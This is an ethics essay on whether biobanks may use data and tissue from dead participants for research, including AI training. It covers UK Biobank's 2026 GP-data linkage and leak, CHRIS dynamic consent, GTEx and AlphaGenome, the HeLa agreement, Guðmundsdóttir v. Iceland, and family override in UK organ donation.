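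In its ethics framework, UK Biobank promised to seek further consent for any activity that the existing consent does not cover. Participants who have died cannot give further consent, but UK Biobank can identify them through linked death records and exclude their data from the new activity. It has an incentive to decide instead that the original consent covers the activity, because that would keep the dataset complete.

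### Forms that ask about death

UK Biobank's consent form is unusual in mentioning death. A 2011 review of 54 biobank consent forms and information documents found only two, one Canadian and one British, that addressed what happens to data and samples after a participant dies. Both ruled out withdrawal after death. Bak and colleagues list similar results from other studies. Three of 14 European biobanks addressed the issue, but none of 30 German consent documents did, nor did any of ten European registries and biobanks for cardiac arrest, which kills most people who have it. These counts are several years old, and newer forms may cover the issue more often.

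According to Ursin and Stuifbergen (2016), the form for the CHRIS study, a health study in northern Italy, asked participants what should happen to their samples and data after their death or a sudden loss of legal capacity. Participants could choose to have them destroyed, anonymised, or made fully available for research within the limits of the original consent.

For AI, the second option gives less control than it may appear to. Researchers can train a model on anonymised data, and a biobank cannot find and remove a record that it has truly anonymised. Destruction prevents new training but does not change existing models.

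Genomics England, a government-owned company set up to sequence 100,000 genomes from NHS patients, gave relatives more say. In 2016, its policy was to keep using a participant's data after death in most cases. If relatives disagreed, the medical team and the company would handle the matter sensitively and usually take the relatives' wishes into consideration. Relatives had no veto, but a participant could not have known from the policy whether the company would follow their own consent or their family's objection.

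Ursin and Stuifbergen propose asking a more precise question at enrolment. Their template offers a choice between these four answers:

- After my death, the biobank may use my data for new types of research that future participants accept as part of their own broad consent.
- It may use them only for the research described in the current information sheet.
- It may use them only for that research, and only for a set number of years.
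- It must delete them.

This would have let Helen refuse unforeseen uses without having to imagine AI. Participants could also review and change their choices through dynamic consent, usually an online system, for as long as they were alive and able to use it.

For people who died without such a choice, Ursin and Stuifbergen recommend that biobanks follow their current practice for living participants. If a biobank now includes a type of research in its ordinary broad consent, it may assume that the dead would have accepted it too. If it asks living participants for separate permission, it should leave the dead out. Ursin and Stuifbergen reason that a person who once volunteered for research probably wanted to help, and would have come to share present attitudes if they had lived. They admit that this approach could include some people in research they would have refused.

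The rule's effect on AI training would depend on how biobanks word their current consent forms. If the general permission covers training a disease model, biobanks could use the records of the dead for this too. If people joining today must tick a separate box before a company can build a commercial model from their data, biobanks could not use the records of the dead for such models. UK Biobank finished recruiting its half-million volunteers in 2010 and has no later enrolment forms for that group, so it would have to consult other biobanks' forms or ask its living participants.

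## Re-contacting participants, and what happens when they cannot be asked

A biobank that is unsure whether an old consent form covers a new use can contact the participant and ask. Re-contact costs money, irritates some participants, and is impossible once a participant has died.

### When biobanks ask again

The most obvious reason to ask participants again is a new kind of use. UK Biobank's plan to study stored biopsies was one example, and the regulator thought it might need further consent. Another arose in 2018, when researchers on the CHRIS study in northern Italy began inviting people to join studies because of genetic variants they carried. *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team first asked participants what they wanted to learn about their own results, then rewrote that question on the consent form around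 four types of result.

When children who joined a biobank with a parent's permission grow up, the biobank has to decide whether to re-contact them. *When children become adults should biobanks re-contact* argues that people who can now decide for themselves should have the chance to do so, including on whether to learn genetic findings about themselves. One reply is that autonomy carries less weight when researchers study stored tissue and never touch the person.

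The biobank usually decides whether an event is serious enough to ask participants for consent again, but the law can require it to ask. Italy's 2003 privacy code required renewed consent for new studies, which is partly why CHRIS built a system for requesting it.

Someone must also decide what it means when a participant does not answer. The consent form of the Mayo Clinic (2015), an American hospital group with its own biobank, treated one box left unticked as the donor's agreement that her next of kin could test her blood sample after her death. CHRIS instead required participants to answer every question before joining. Even there, a participant who never returns to the form keeps the settings she chose on the first day.

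### Dynamic consent

CHRIS was an early user of dynamic consent, in which participants see and change their permissions through an online platform. Teare, Prictor and Kaye (2020), in *Reflections on dynamic consent in biomedical research*, trace the idea to the difficulty of agreeing to "future research" and report that various projects had trialled it over 12 years.

The CHRIS team enrolled 13,393 adults from one rural district between 2011 and 2018. To join, participants had to agree to certain terms, such as storage in the biobank, and they could reverse that agreement only by withdrawing. They could choose freely about data sharing, re-contact, the return of results, and what should happen after death or a loss of capacity, and could change those choices later by logging in or telephoning.

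On that last question, 86% left their samples and data available for research within the limits of the consent, 9% wanted them anonymised, and 5% wanted them destroyed. About one participant in seven therefore chose something that UK Biobank's form did not offer.

Critics of dynamic consent worry that repeated requests cause consent fatigue, so that people click through without thinking. They also worry about people who are uncomfortable online, and the oldest CHRIS participants did find the platform harder to use. Mascalzoni and colleagues reply that CHRIS does not ask about every study and offers paper and telephone alternatives. They are assessing their own project, but their figures suggest that fatigue was not the problem. Only 22 people had changed any answer by 2018, eight of them on questions about death or incapacity. Half of the changes came within about 18 days of joining, which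 looks more like second thoughts about the first visit than a response to new research.

### Whether donors' preferences last

The small number of changes could mean that people's wishes are stable, or that people seldom log in to revise them. A survey at a large American DNA biobank supports the second explanation. Sharp, Hathcock and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the stability of biobank donor preferences regarding sample use*, compared what donors said at enrollment with what they said in a later survey about whether their next of kin should have access to their samples after their death. The survey had 66 items, and 1,164 people completed it, a response rate of 72%.

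For 40% of the 1,164 donors surveyed, the access choice they made at enrollment conflicted with their survey answer. Of these, 94% had restricted access at enrollment but were comfortable with wider access when surveyed. Roughly 440 donors, or 38% of the total, therefore had a restriction on file that they no longer felt they needed. If they had died before the survey, the biobank would have kept enforcing it.

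The survey shows that an answer given at enrolment can be a poor guide to what someone wants years later, and that asking people directly reveals changes an online portal may miss. It does not show that donors generally become more permissive. The question concerned relatives, and people may feel differently about companies or AI developers. Expressing comfort in a survey is also a smaller step than changing an instruction.

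A smaller study suggests that individuals can change their minds while overall preferences barely change. In *Cancer patient perceptions on the ethical and legal issues related to biobanking*, researchers asked 45 patients twice which type of consent they preferred. Twenty changed their answer, but support for one-time consent rose only from 67% to 72%. A biobank that knows its participants' average preference may therefore still be wrong about what any one of them wants.

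### Demonstrated consent

Barnes, Aboy and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI*, propose a way to keep donors informed without making them manage their settings. It works as follows:

1. The donor gives broad consent, which she can narrow if she wishes.
2. The biobank creates a digital token for each sample on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter afterwards. The token records what the sample is, where it is stored and what the donor allows.
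3. When a researcher requests the sample, a program checks the request against the donor's permissions and grants access only if they match.
4. Each use adds an entry to the record.
5. A chatbot that can search the record and the study documents answers the donor's questions in language she can follow. She can change her permissions or withdraw at any time, or ignore the system altogether.

The proposal responds to a debate about how much to ask of donors. *Broad consent for biobanks is best* (Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues, 2019) argues for one broad permission with continuing information, such as a yearly summary. Barnes and colleagues accept most of that reasoning but think donors should be able to look up their own samples whenever they like. They had no working prototype when they published. Barnes runs AminoChain, which sells blockchain products to biobanks, and two of the co-authors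 advise it.

Alexiou, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) raise several objections in *On the Complexities of Enabling Demonstrated Consent*. An unalterable ledger is hard to reconcile with the GDPR's right to erasure. The chatbot may describe a study wrongly even when given the study documents, and nobody has settled what error rate would be acceptable. Better models have probably eased this second problem since early 2025, but they do not help with the third, which is that the donor could not check the record meant to earn her trust. A service provider would run the private blockchain, and she would see it only through the chatbot. Alexiou and colleagues therefore ask why an ordinary database would not do.

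In a separate commentary, *Consent, Legal Certainty and the Need for Governance*, Bartlett, Bowden and colleagues (2025) point out that a chatbot which adapts its explanations to each person gives every donor different information. After a donor's death, the biobank might have to read her old chats to work out what she had agreed to.

After donors died, the program would go on enforcing whatever restrictions they had left, but there would be nobody to read the growing record of new uses. Alexiou and colleagues also ask whether a donor who never uses the chatbot remains under broad consent. Barnes and colleagues say that donors need never use it, which implies that she does. In that case, the system could not tell whether a silent donor was content or dead unless someone reported the death.

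### UK Biobank in 2026

UK Biobank gained a major new source of data and suffered a serious security incident within about ten weeks in 2026. It did not ask participants for fresh consent in either case.

On 10 February, the government issued a notice that allows NHS England to pass coded GP records to UK Biobank and other studies whose participants have consented. The codes cover diagnoses, symptoms, medicines, referrals and test results, but not letters or notes of conversations. Until then, UK Biobank had no central way to obtain all the GP records in England, although emergency legislation had let researchers use GP data for COVID-19 studies.

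UK Biobank told participants in England that they "don't need to do anything new", because they had agreed to share all their medical records when they joined. This argument is stronger than the one about biopsies, since a GP record is plainly a medical record. Participants who disliked the change could still withdraw. If Helen Marsh had joined in 2008 and died in 2025, she could not withdraw, and her consent to the use of her records after death would cover her GP history too. In June, UK Biobank said it would not release newly linked data until it had a system to stop researchers taking participants' records off its platform.

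UK Biobank had already agreed to that condition for GP data in 2025, with NHS England and the government. The need for the system became clear before it was ready. On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher warned that someone was offering participants' records on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) describes three such listings. One advertised de-identified records on all 500,000 participants. The hospital concerned said that a postgraduate had exported the data using a colleague's login. Alibaba, which owns Xianyu, removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data.

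UK Biobank agreed with the government not to tell participants before a minister's statement to Parliament on 23 April. It began emailing about 313,000 people on 28 April and spread the emails over four days, partly to avoid spam filters and partly so that its call centre could cope. It posted letters to another 112,000 between 1 and 7 May. Many participants had already heard the news from the media, and the committee found that the delay caused more dissatisfaction than anything else.

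The messages told people what had happened and left them free to withdraw, so anyone who did not respond stayed in the study. By 22 May, 276 people had asked to withdraw and 158 had confirmed, or fewer than four in every 10,000 contacted.

About 78,000 of the original volunteers received no message. Some 57,000 had died, 10,000 had asked UK Biobank not to contact them, 9,000 had no valid contact details and 2,000 had fully withdrawn. The committee recommended that UK Biobank seek contact details for all its participants and arrange to reach everyone on the same day. This would help those without valid contact details but not those who had died, whose relatives the recommendation does not mention. If the dead would have withdrawn at the same rate as the living, about 20 of them would have left, but nobody can tell which ones.

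### Substitutes for asking

In *The ethics of dead participants*, Ursin and Stuifbergen compare several policies for material from people who can no longer answer.

| Policy | What it would mean for AI training | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze use at what was known in life | No new types of model after the person's death | The person agreed to research that nobody could yet foresee |
| Destroy the material at death | No further training on the person's data | It wastes data and may defeat the person's wish to help |
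| Moratorium | Training waits until some years after death | It loses research time |
| Time limit | No new training after a set number of years | It discards data that are still useful |
| Ask relatives | The biobank must find the next of kin and get their permission | They may be hard to reach, misjudge the person's wishes or have conflicting interests |
| Let an ethics committee or other authority decide | The committee rules on the new use | It may decide against the interests of the person, relatives or researchers |
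| Follow what living participants accept | Training goes ahead if current broad consent includes it | It may include people who would have refused |

They also consider treating dead biobank participants like hospital patients who never consented to research, but reject this because the participants did decide to contribute. Researchers may often use such patients' leftover tissue only if it is anonymised, or if the research is important and impossible otherwise.

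AI training weakens the two time-based policies. A ten-year limit keeps a person's records out of new projects from the eleventh year, but a model trained on them in the ninth can stay in use. A moratorium only delays training on the data.

A biobank that freezes a dead participant's data must choose which date to use. Generative AI was common knowledge when Helen died in 2025, but the form she would have signed in 2008 does not mention it. If the biobank allowed the uses known in her lifetime, it could train a generative model on her data, but if it went by her enrolment papers, it might not be able to.

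Asking relatives makes most sense when the research could harm them. The Mayo Clinic's form gave them no say over research. At death the sample became a gift to the clinic, "even if your family wishes that you had not donated". Ursin and Stuifbergen would turn to an authority such as an ethics committee only when the person recorded no choice and no guidelines apply. Even then, they want the authority to be guided by what living participants currently accept.

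### Applying the rule to a generative model

Ursin and Stuifbergen's rule lets a biobank use the data of the dead for research that its current broad consent covers, but not for research that needs separate consent from living participants. Any specific restriction that the dead person left overrides the rule. The rule can also become stricter if people come to reject research they once accepted, which protects the dead from their earlier choices.

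Suppose a company wants to use a biobank's records, including those of the dead, to train a generative model that produces complete patient histories. The first difficulty is deciding what "type of research" this is. If it counts as research on disease, ordinary broad consent already covers it, including for the dead, even though perhaps no living participant has thought about generative models. If it counts as a separate type, the biobank must find out what living participants think. UK Biobank has no recent enrolment forms to draw on, and the small number of people who left after the April incident doesn't show what participants think about AI.

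Excluding the dead from any use that needs separate consent can also give an odd result. CHRIS asked participants separately whether it could share their coded data through research databases, and 98.6% agreed. Ursin and Stuifbergen treat a separate question as a sign that a use is controversial. If a biobank copied the CHRIS form and then applied their rule to its older collections, it would have to exclude the dead from a use that almost every living participant accepts, while a biobank that never asked the question could include them.

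The rule is also meant to follow changing attitudes, but a trained model does not change with them. If participants accept generative training in 2026 and reject it in 2035, the biobank can refuse new projects, but the rule does not cover models that already exist. Living participants may also accept a risky use partly because they can withdraw if it goes badly, so their agreement is weaker evidence of what people who can no longer withdraw would accept.

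The rule presumes altruism from the dead person's own decision to volunteer, so it has no basis when the person never made that decision. That is the case for a child whose parents enrolled her and who died before anyone could ask her, and for Helen's conversations with the chatbot, which she never offered for research.

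## Family permission and objection over genomes and tissue

When someone who never volunteered for research dies, researchers who want his tissue or genome usually turn to his relatives. A relative may speak for him, reporting or guessing what he would have wanted, and may also claim a say of her own because his genome reveals part of hers. The ethicist Marieke Bak adds in *Data of the dead participant* that relatives may be distressed to discover a use that nobody agreed to.

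Authority to speak for a dead person and the claim that comes from sharing their genes often belong to different people. A second wife may have full authority to speak for her husband despite being no closer to him genetically than a stranger, while a brother he had not seen for decades, who shares about half his DNA, may have none.

### How much DNA relatives share

A person carries two copies of almost every stretch of DNA, one from each parent, and passes one of the two to each child. Parent and child therefore share half their DNA, and grandparent and grandchild share a quarter on average.

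Siblings share half their DNA on average. At any position, there is a 1 in 2 chance that the mother passed the same copy to both children, and the same chance for the father. Siblings therefore match on both copies at a quarter of positions, on one copy at half, and on neither at a quarter, which gives (¼ × 1) + (½ × ½) + (¼ × 0) = ½. Most pairs share between about 40% and 60%.

These fractions refer to DNA inherited from the same recent ancestor. Any two people's DNA is about 99.9% identical, so the fractions matter for the small part of the genome that varies.

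Suppose Helen Marsh carried one copy of a rare variant that greatly raises the risk of bowel cancer. A stranger's chance of carrying it is well under 1%, but each of her children has a 50% chance and each grandchild a 25% chance. Anyone who finds the variant in Helen's genome and knows her family learns these odds without a sample from her descendants. Her genome reveals nothing about the genetic risk of her husband, who is her executor.

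### How GTEx asked families

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds the Genotype-Tissue Expression project (GTEx), which studies how active each gene is in different parts of the same body. Researchers take small samples from up to 36 organs and tissues per donor, more than any living person could give. The Common Rule does not cover the dead, and some collection sites' ethics boards decided that the project did not need their review.

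GTEx nevertheless required permission from the next of kin. *Genomic Research with Organs and Tissues Originating from Transplant Donors* attributes this to the number of tissues, the depth of the genetic analysis, the sharing of data and samples with other researchers, and the breadth of future uses. A donor card would rarely have been enough, because under the current version of the Uniform Anatomical Gift Act, the model law that most American states follow, a driving licence that says only "organ donor" permits transplantation and therapy but not research.

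The staff who had asked a family about transplantation also asked about research. According to *Transcription readthrough is prevalent in healthy human tissues*, which uses the data, relatives agreed in writing or in a recorded conversation, usually through an addendum to an existing donation form. Relatives had little time to decide, because genetic material decays and surgeons had to remove the samples as soon as possible after taking any organs for transplant.

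*Authorization of Tissues from Deceased Patients for Genetic Research* reports telephone interviews with 413 families, of whom 76.8% had agreed to donate tissue to the Genotype-Tissue Expression (GTEx) project. All the families had already donated for transplantation, so the figure probably overstates how many families in general would agree.

A Temple University summary of related research reports that families who agreed were more likely than those who refused to know that a security breach could reveal the patient's identity, but were less worried about it. This is some evidence that they did not agree out of ignorance.

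Relatives were less clear about whether they would receive results. Siminoff, Traino and colleagues (2016), in *Family decision maker perspectives on the return of genetic results*, interviewed 55 relatives who had made the decision about donation. Nearly all wanted some genetic results, and 85% wanted to know about diseases that could affect their children. GTEx returns no results, but only 60% had understood this. Relatives were four times as likely to know the policy if the staff member reported discussing it with them.

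Siminoff, Wilson-Genderson and colleagues (2018), in *Consent to a Postmortem Tissue Procurement Study*, studied 188 relatives who had consented and found three patterns of understanding. A relative's pattern was linked to whether the staff member had used the project's brochure. A daughter who signs partly because she hopes to learn her own risk of disease is deciding for herself as well as for her father, but the form records only her decision for him.

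At least 24 GTEx donors turned out to have received a transplant. Their relatives had in effect authorized sequencing of the original donor's DNA as well, and that donor might still be alive, since living donors supply over 40% of transplanted kidneys. One argument for going ahead was that an organ belongs to the body it is in, so if the recipient was free to damage it by drinking, his family should be free to donate it to research. According to the case study, this argument has some legal force, but the original donor may already have chosen which purposes the organ could serve, and a living donor may have a privacy interest in how researchers use and share the genetic material. NIH withdrew the tissue before sequencing it, partly because organs with foreign DNA would have complicated a study that compares tissues within one body.

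### From GTEx to AlphaGenome

AlphaGenome, a model from Google DeepMind, takes up to a million letters of DNA and predicts how the sequence affects gene activity. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) lists the GTEx portal among the sources of the model's training and evaluation data. The model's download page, Hugging Face's *AlphaGenome*, states that the training data included GTEx.

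The model learned to predict laboratory measurements from the reference genome, a standard human sequence, rather than from the donors' own genomes. *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations* explains that for GTEx tissues, the target was each gene's average activity across donors. In a tissue with 500 donors, each person would contribute 0.2% of that average. A model trained this way can reveal almost nothing about any donor's children, so relatives' claim to protect themselves is weak here.

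Their other claim, to speak for the dead, is harder to dismiss. The families gave permission for broad future research, and a model of how genes work fits that description. But the relatives whom Siminoff and colleagues interviewed had decided more than ten years before the AlphaGenome paper appeared, and a company had no obligation to go back to them. Google DeepMind left the GTEx data out of the training dataset it released, citing licensing restrictions. It still released the model's weights, which those data helped to set, to anyone who accepts its non-commercial terms, so the release includes what the model learned from the GTEx measurements but not the measurements themselves.

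### Who counts as next of kin

Tissue laws rank relatives so that a hospital knows whom to ask. The Human Tissue Act 2004, which covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, followed scandals over hospitals that had kept organs, including children's. The Act and the American model law both put the dead person's own decision first, then the decision of anyone the person appointed.

| Order | Human Tissue Act 2004 | Uniform Anatomical Gift Act (2006 version) |
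|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spouse or partner | Spouse |
| 2 | Parents and children | Adult children |
| 3 | Brothers and sisters | Parents |
| 4 | Grandparents and grandchildren | Adult brothers and sisters |
| 5 | Nieces and nephews | Adult grandchildren |
| 6 | Step-parents | Grandparents |
| 7 | Half-brothers and half-sisters | An adult who showed the person special care and concern |
| 8 | Friends of long standing | The person's guardian, then anyone else entitled to dispose of the body |

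The order is based on how close lawmakers assumed people were in life, and has little to do with genes. The British list ranks a step-parent above a half-sister, though a step-parent shares none of the person's DNA by descent and a half-sister shares about a quarter. If Helen had left no decision and appointed nobody, her husband would come first in both systems.

The two laws differ when relatives of equal rank disagree. Suppose Helen's husband had died before her, her parents were dead, and researchers wanted her tissue. Under the British Act, permission from either her son or her daughter would be legally enough, even if the other objected. Under the American model law, one child could give permission only if neither that child nor the recipient knew of an objection from the other. Once an objection is known, permission requires a majority of the children who are reasonably available,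 so an even split between her son and daughter would block the donation.

*The INTEGRITY guidelines*, issued in 2026 for research on deceased organ donors, recommend handling such conflicts the same way as conflicts over transplantation. They also tell relatives to put the donor's known or expected values first, which rules out deciding on their own preferences. That is sensible for an operation on the donor's body, but it gives no obvious weight to a daughter's objection that the research would sequence half of her own DNA.

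These rankings also stop applying before most AI developers become involved. As *From Beyond the Grave* explains, the British Act's definition of relevant material excludes cell lines and DNA that a laboratory has already extracted. The separate offence of analysing DNA without consent concerns bodily material. Neither rule gives a relative control over a genome sequence already stored in a file.

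### The HeLa agreement

In 1951, doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital took cells from Henrietta Lacks's cervical tumour without her knowledge. She died soon afterwards. Her cells, known as HeLa, were the first human cells that scientists could grow indefinitely, and laboratories around the world still use them. A journal published her name in 1971, and a bestselling book made her family famous in 2010.

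In March 2013, a German group published the genome of a HeLa cell line and put the data online. *HeLa Cell Sequela* (2013), an editorial in the journal that published the work, says that the researchers withdrew the data after the Lacks family raised concerns about genetic privacy. The German group had broken no law. The NIH director, Francis Collins, said in WAMC's *Decades After Lacks' Death, Family Gets a Say on Her Cells* (2013) that the sequence contained information that Henrietta Lacks might have passed to her children and grandchildren.

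NIH had reasons of its own to settle the matter. According to *Post-identifiability in changing sociotechnological genomic data environments*, it had funded a second HeLa genome, which *Nature* had already accepted for publication, and neither the reviewers nor the journal had raised privacy as a problem. After three meetings with the family, NIH announced an agreement that August. Researchers who want the sequence must:

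- use it only for biomedical research
- say whether the work could lead to a patent or a commercial product
- make no attempt to contact the family
- acknowledge Lacks and her family in publications
- deposit any new HeLa genome in the same NIH database

Requests go to a working group, which checks them against these terms and reports to a committee that advises the NIH director, who makes the final decision. Approval lasts a year, according to EGA's *HeLa Cell Genome Sequencing Studies*. The working group also asks whether a project is trying to establish the ancestry of the cells. In the first round, in September 2013, it recommended approving four of six requests and asked for more information on the other two, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *NIH Approves First Uses of HeLa Genome* (2013).

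The Lacks family began with two seats on the working group that reviews requests for HeLa genome data. By December 2024 it had three of eight, according to *HeLa Genome Data Access Working Group Report Findings to the ACD* (Graham and Jorgenson, 2024). The group had by then evaluated 98 requests. NIH had approved 91 and turned down one, and its staff had rejected five because the applicants did not answer questions. The remaining request, from the University of Queensland, proposed to repeat an earlier analysis of genes that move around the genome, and the group found that it met the terms. NIH (2023) had already counted 90 approvals in its tenth-anniversary release, so it approved only one more request in the next sixteen months.

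Relatives therefore have a say in decisions but cannot veto them, which seems to be roughly what they asked for. David Lacks Jr., a grandson who sits on the group, says in NCI at Frederick's *NIH–Lacks Family Partnership Gives Henrietta Lacks’ Descendants a Seat at the Table* that "Our concerns weren't about stopping science," and that the family usually learned of uses afterwards, through the media.

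The HeLa agreement covers only the genome sequence, not the cells, so a laboratory can grow HeLa without asking anyone. It also depends on cooperation. In its notice to researchers, NIH (2013) "strongly encourages" those it funds to plan for depositing their HeLa genomes, and it has little influence over laboratories abroad with other funding.

None of the working group's published questions concerns AI. A company could presumably obtain the sequence to train a biomedical model if it declared its commercial plans. The model would remain after the company's one-year access to the sequence expired.

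Few other families could expect the treatment the Lackses received. NIH could negotiate with them because their identity was public, which is also why the sequence exposed them. GTEx has hundreds of donors, whose names researchers never see. A committee for each family would be unworkable, and finding the relatives would reduce their privacy.

### Guðmundsdóttir v. Iceland

Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir went to court over a 1998 Icelandic law that allowed a private company to build a database from the medical records of the whole population, living and dead. The licence went to deCODE Genetics, which planned to link the records to genealogies and genetic data. Living people could opt out, but according to the notes to the bill, they were not meant to opt out on behalf of their dead parents.

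Guðmundsdóttir's father had died in 1991, when she was a small child. In 2000, her guardian asked the Medical Director of Health to keep his records out, and the Director refused. The district court sided with the state. The Icelandic Supreme Court's *Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir vs. The State of Iceland* (2003) reversed that decision, in four steps:

1. **She could not act for her father.** Personal rights end at death in Icelandic law unless a statute says otherwise, and the opt-out belonged only to the patient.
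2. **She could act for herself.** Her father's records might reveal hereditary characteristics that she shared. The state had offered no expert evidence against this.
3. **The law did not protect her privacy well enough.** The court accepted that the planned encryption was secure, but it appeared to cover only the identity number. Age, home district, marital status, education, occupation and a particular disease could together identify someone even with names removed. Supervision by public bodies could not make up for the lack of clear rules in the statute.
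4. **Nothing in the law excluded her objection.** The opt-out clause neither gave nor denied a child this right, so the court recognized it.

Building of the database had not begun by the time of the judgment, and the court noted doubts that it ever would.

The third step limits how far the ruling can help relatives elsewhere. In *Judgment on the Health Sector Database*, Persónuvernd, Iceland's data protection authority, reads the judgment as allowing such a database without consent if the legislature does its utmost to stop anyone tracing the data to individuals. A better-drafted law might therefore have defeated her claim. The state's lawyers had told the court that the database would give out only anonymous statistics, much as a developer might say that a medical model releases only predictions. The court did not accept this assurance because no rule guaranteed it. By that reasoning, a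 developer would need enforceable limits on what a model can reveal, not just a promise.

In *An analysis of the Icelandic Supreme Court judgement* (2004), the legal scholar Renate Gertz criticized the second step. She asked why, if shared DNA gives a person a right to object, every Icelander wouldn't have that right, given how genetically alike the population is supposed to be. This objection is weak because the DNA that everyone shares reveals nothing private, whereas a father's rare variant changes what an insurer can infer about his daughter but barely changes what it can infer about her neighbour.

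Her other two objections are better. The same logic would let a daughter object to the use of her living father's records, though he could answer that the records are his and that he wants them used. Guðmundsdóttir's father had left no known wish, so the court never had to weigh a child's privacy against a parent's consent. The same logic would also let a granddaughter object to the use of her grandfather's records, since they share 25% of their DNA, and there is no natural place to stop because the shared fraction halves with each further generation.

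The court also did not have to deal with a divided family. Two of the father's sons had agreed in writing to the case. If they had wanted his records used for research, their sister's objection would still have removed data that described them as much as her.

### Telling relatives what the data show

Relatives sometimes want findings disclosed. After a participant's death, for example, a researcher may find a genetic variant that a daughter could act on by having early screening. According to Bak and colleagues, the usual view in the literature is that researchers may offer a finding if the test is reliable, the risk is serious and something can be done about it. Whether researchers must seek out relatives is a separate question, because they don't have the relationship with the family that they had with the participant.

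Several writers therefore prefer passive disclosure, in which relatives receive findings only if they ask, with exceptions for very dangerous variants. This saves money and protects people who would rather not know. But a relative who does not know a finding exists has no reason to ask. Relying on one relative to tell the others also works badly. In a British study of 13 relatives who received such results, families were unsure who had been told, and several would have preferred to hear from the researchers directly.

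The person someone chooses to receive their genomic results after death may not be the one entitled to them by law. *Discordance in selected designee for return of genomic findings* describes a trial for people with suspected hereditary bowel cancer that began asking participants who should receive their results if they died before getting them. Bak and colleagues report that 69% of the 61 participants asked had an estate plan, and that a third of those had named someone other than their executor to receive the results. American privacy law treats the executor as the patient, so without the question the results could have gone to someone the participant had not chosen.

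If nobody asked the person before death, a representative must decide for them. The representative would normally follow the person's stated wishes or, if those are unknown, a best guess at them, and otherwise the person's best interests. Breitkopf and colleagues reject that sequence for genetic results. They recommend that the representative follow any wish the participant expressed and otherwise weigh the participant's privacy against the relative's interest in knowing. Few other rules have one person consider both kinds of family claim.

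The hardest case is when the person refused before death. Most members of research ethics boards think researchers should honour the refusal, while participants and relatives are more divided. Those who would override it argue that information about inherited risk belongs to the whole family. But a promise of confidentiality means little if it lapses at death, and patients who learned that it did might avoid research.

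One relative's test result can also reveal another's genetic status. If Helen's grandson tests positive for her variant, the result shows that his mother almost certainly carries it too, even if she had decided not to find out.

AI may produce new findings about dead participants after a study has ended. Many genomes contain variants that nobody can yet interpret, and most ethics board members in the surveys would not report these to a dead participant's family. Avsec and colleagues suggest that AlphaGenome's predictions could help interpret some of them, but caution that the model predicts molecular effects, not disease. A laboratory that runs old genomes through such a model could therefore find a reason for concern about a family's health years after the death, when the project has no money left to confirm it. *Ethical considerations in forensic genetics research on tissue samples collected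 post-mortem*, which draws on two studies in Cape Town, advises researchers to budget from the start for confirming such findings and to have a genetic counsellor give families the results.

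## Family override in organ donation

Organ donation shows how much a dead person's recorded decision counts when relatives disagree with it. In the UK, joining the NHS Organ Donor Register is legally valid consent, but doctors normally do not remove the organs if the family strongly objects. A family override is a refusal by relatives that stops a donation the dead person had registered or expressed a wish to make. NHS Blood and Transplant (2026), the agency that runs organ donation in the UK, counted 167 overrides in the year to March 2026.

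### The steps of a donation

Most deceased donors die on a ventilator in intensive care. In donation after brain death, tests confirm that the brain has permanently stopped working while the ventilator keeps the heart beating. In donation after circulatory death, doctors conclude that treatment can no longer help, withdraw it, and wait for the heart to stop before surgeons remove the organs.

Suppose Helen Marsh had joined the register and later had a fatal stroke in England. The process would go roughly as follows:

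1. Her doctors refer her to the agency when they suspect brain death or plan to withdraw treatment.
2. A specialist nurse checks the register, which may hold a decision to donate, a decision not to, or the name of someone Helen chose to decide for her.
3. The nurse, usually with a doctor, tells her husband and children about her decision and asks whether she had said anything different since. The nurse also asks about her medical history, travel and behaviour, which affect whether her organs are safe to use.
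4. If a coroner has to investigate the death, the coroner must also agree.
5. The clinical team decides whether to go ahead. Helen's registration makes it lawful to remove her organs, but no law obliges a surgeon to do so.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on the Potential Donor Audit* (2025) covers 35,467 deaths in the year to March 2025, of which 6,880 met the criteria for referral. Staff asked 2,911 families about donation. Of these, 1,713 agreed, and 1,398 patients became donors.

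Families can stop a donation before anyone formally asks them. In 57 cases, relatives told staff in advance that they would refuse. Family pressure or an early refusal was also the main reason doctors did not test 89 patients for brain death. The consent rate counts only formal conversations, so it probably misses some overrides. Families can also withdraw consent after giving it. A board report by NHS Blood and Transplant (2026) says that more families than usual did so in April 2026, and links this to delays in retrieving the organs.

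The audit also includes cases in which staff could not find any relatives. Donation could proceed in ten where the patient had decided to donate, but not in 21 others where the patient had made no such decision. Deemed consent, the rule that treats silence as agreement, evidently does not work without a family, perhaps because nobody else can confirm that the person met its conditions.

### Legal right and practice in the UK

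All four UK nations now have deemed consent, which began in Wales in December 2015, England in May 2020, Scotland in March 2021 and Northern Ireland in June 2023, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Opt out legislation reports*. In most of the UK, the rule applies to adults who had lived in the nation for more than a year, could understand the rule, and had neither made a decision about donation nor appointed someone to make it. In Scotland, it applies from the age of 16.

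As with tissue for research, a person's own decision comes first. A registration counts if the person made it freely and with the information they needed, and in Scotland telling someone is also enough. The gap between law and practice is widest in Wales, where NHS Blood and Transplant's *Families saying no to donation results in missed transplant opportunities* (2016) states that a family has "no legal right" to override a registered decision. Relatives can show that the person did not want to donate, but they cannot legally substitute their own wishes for the person's.

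In practice, families can override consent to donation. The same document says that donation does not go ahead anywhere in the UK if, after staff have answered the family's questions, the family still feels strongly that it cannot support donation. Ten years later, the agency still says that donation under deemed consent can proceed only with the family's support. An independent evaluation of the English law (McLaughlin et al., 2024) also describes a "soft" opt-out system, in which families can override. A "hard" system would put the dead person's decision first whatever the family thought.

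### The United States, Spain and New Zealand

The United States comes closest to enforcing the donor's decision. Under the 2006 version of the Uniform Anatomical Gift Act, only the donor can revoke a gift made by an adult, although parents can revoke the gift of a child who dies under 18. Under this rule, called first-person authorization, staff tell the family about the donation and ask for a medical history, but they do not need the family's permission.

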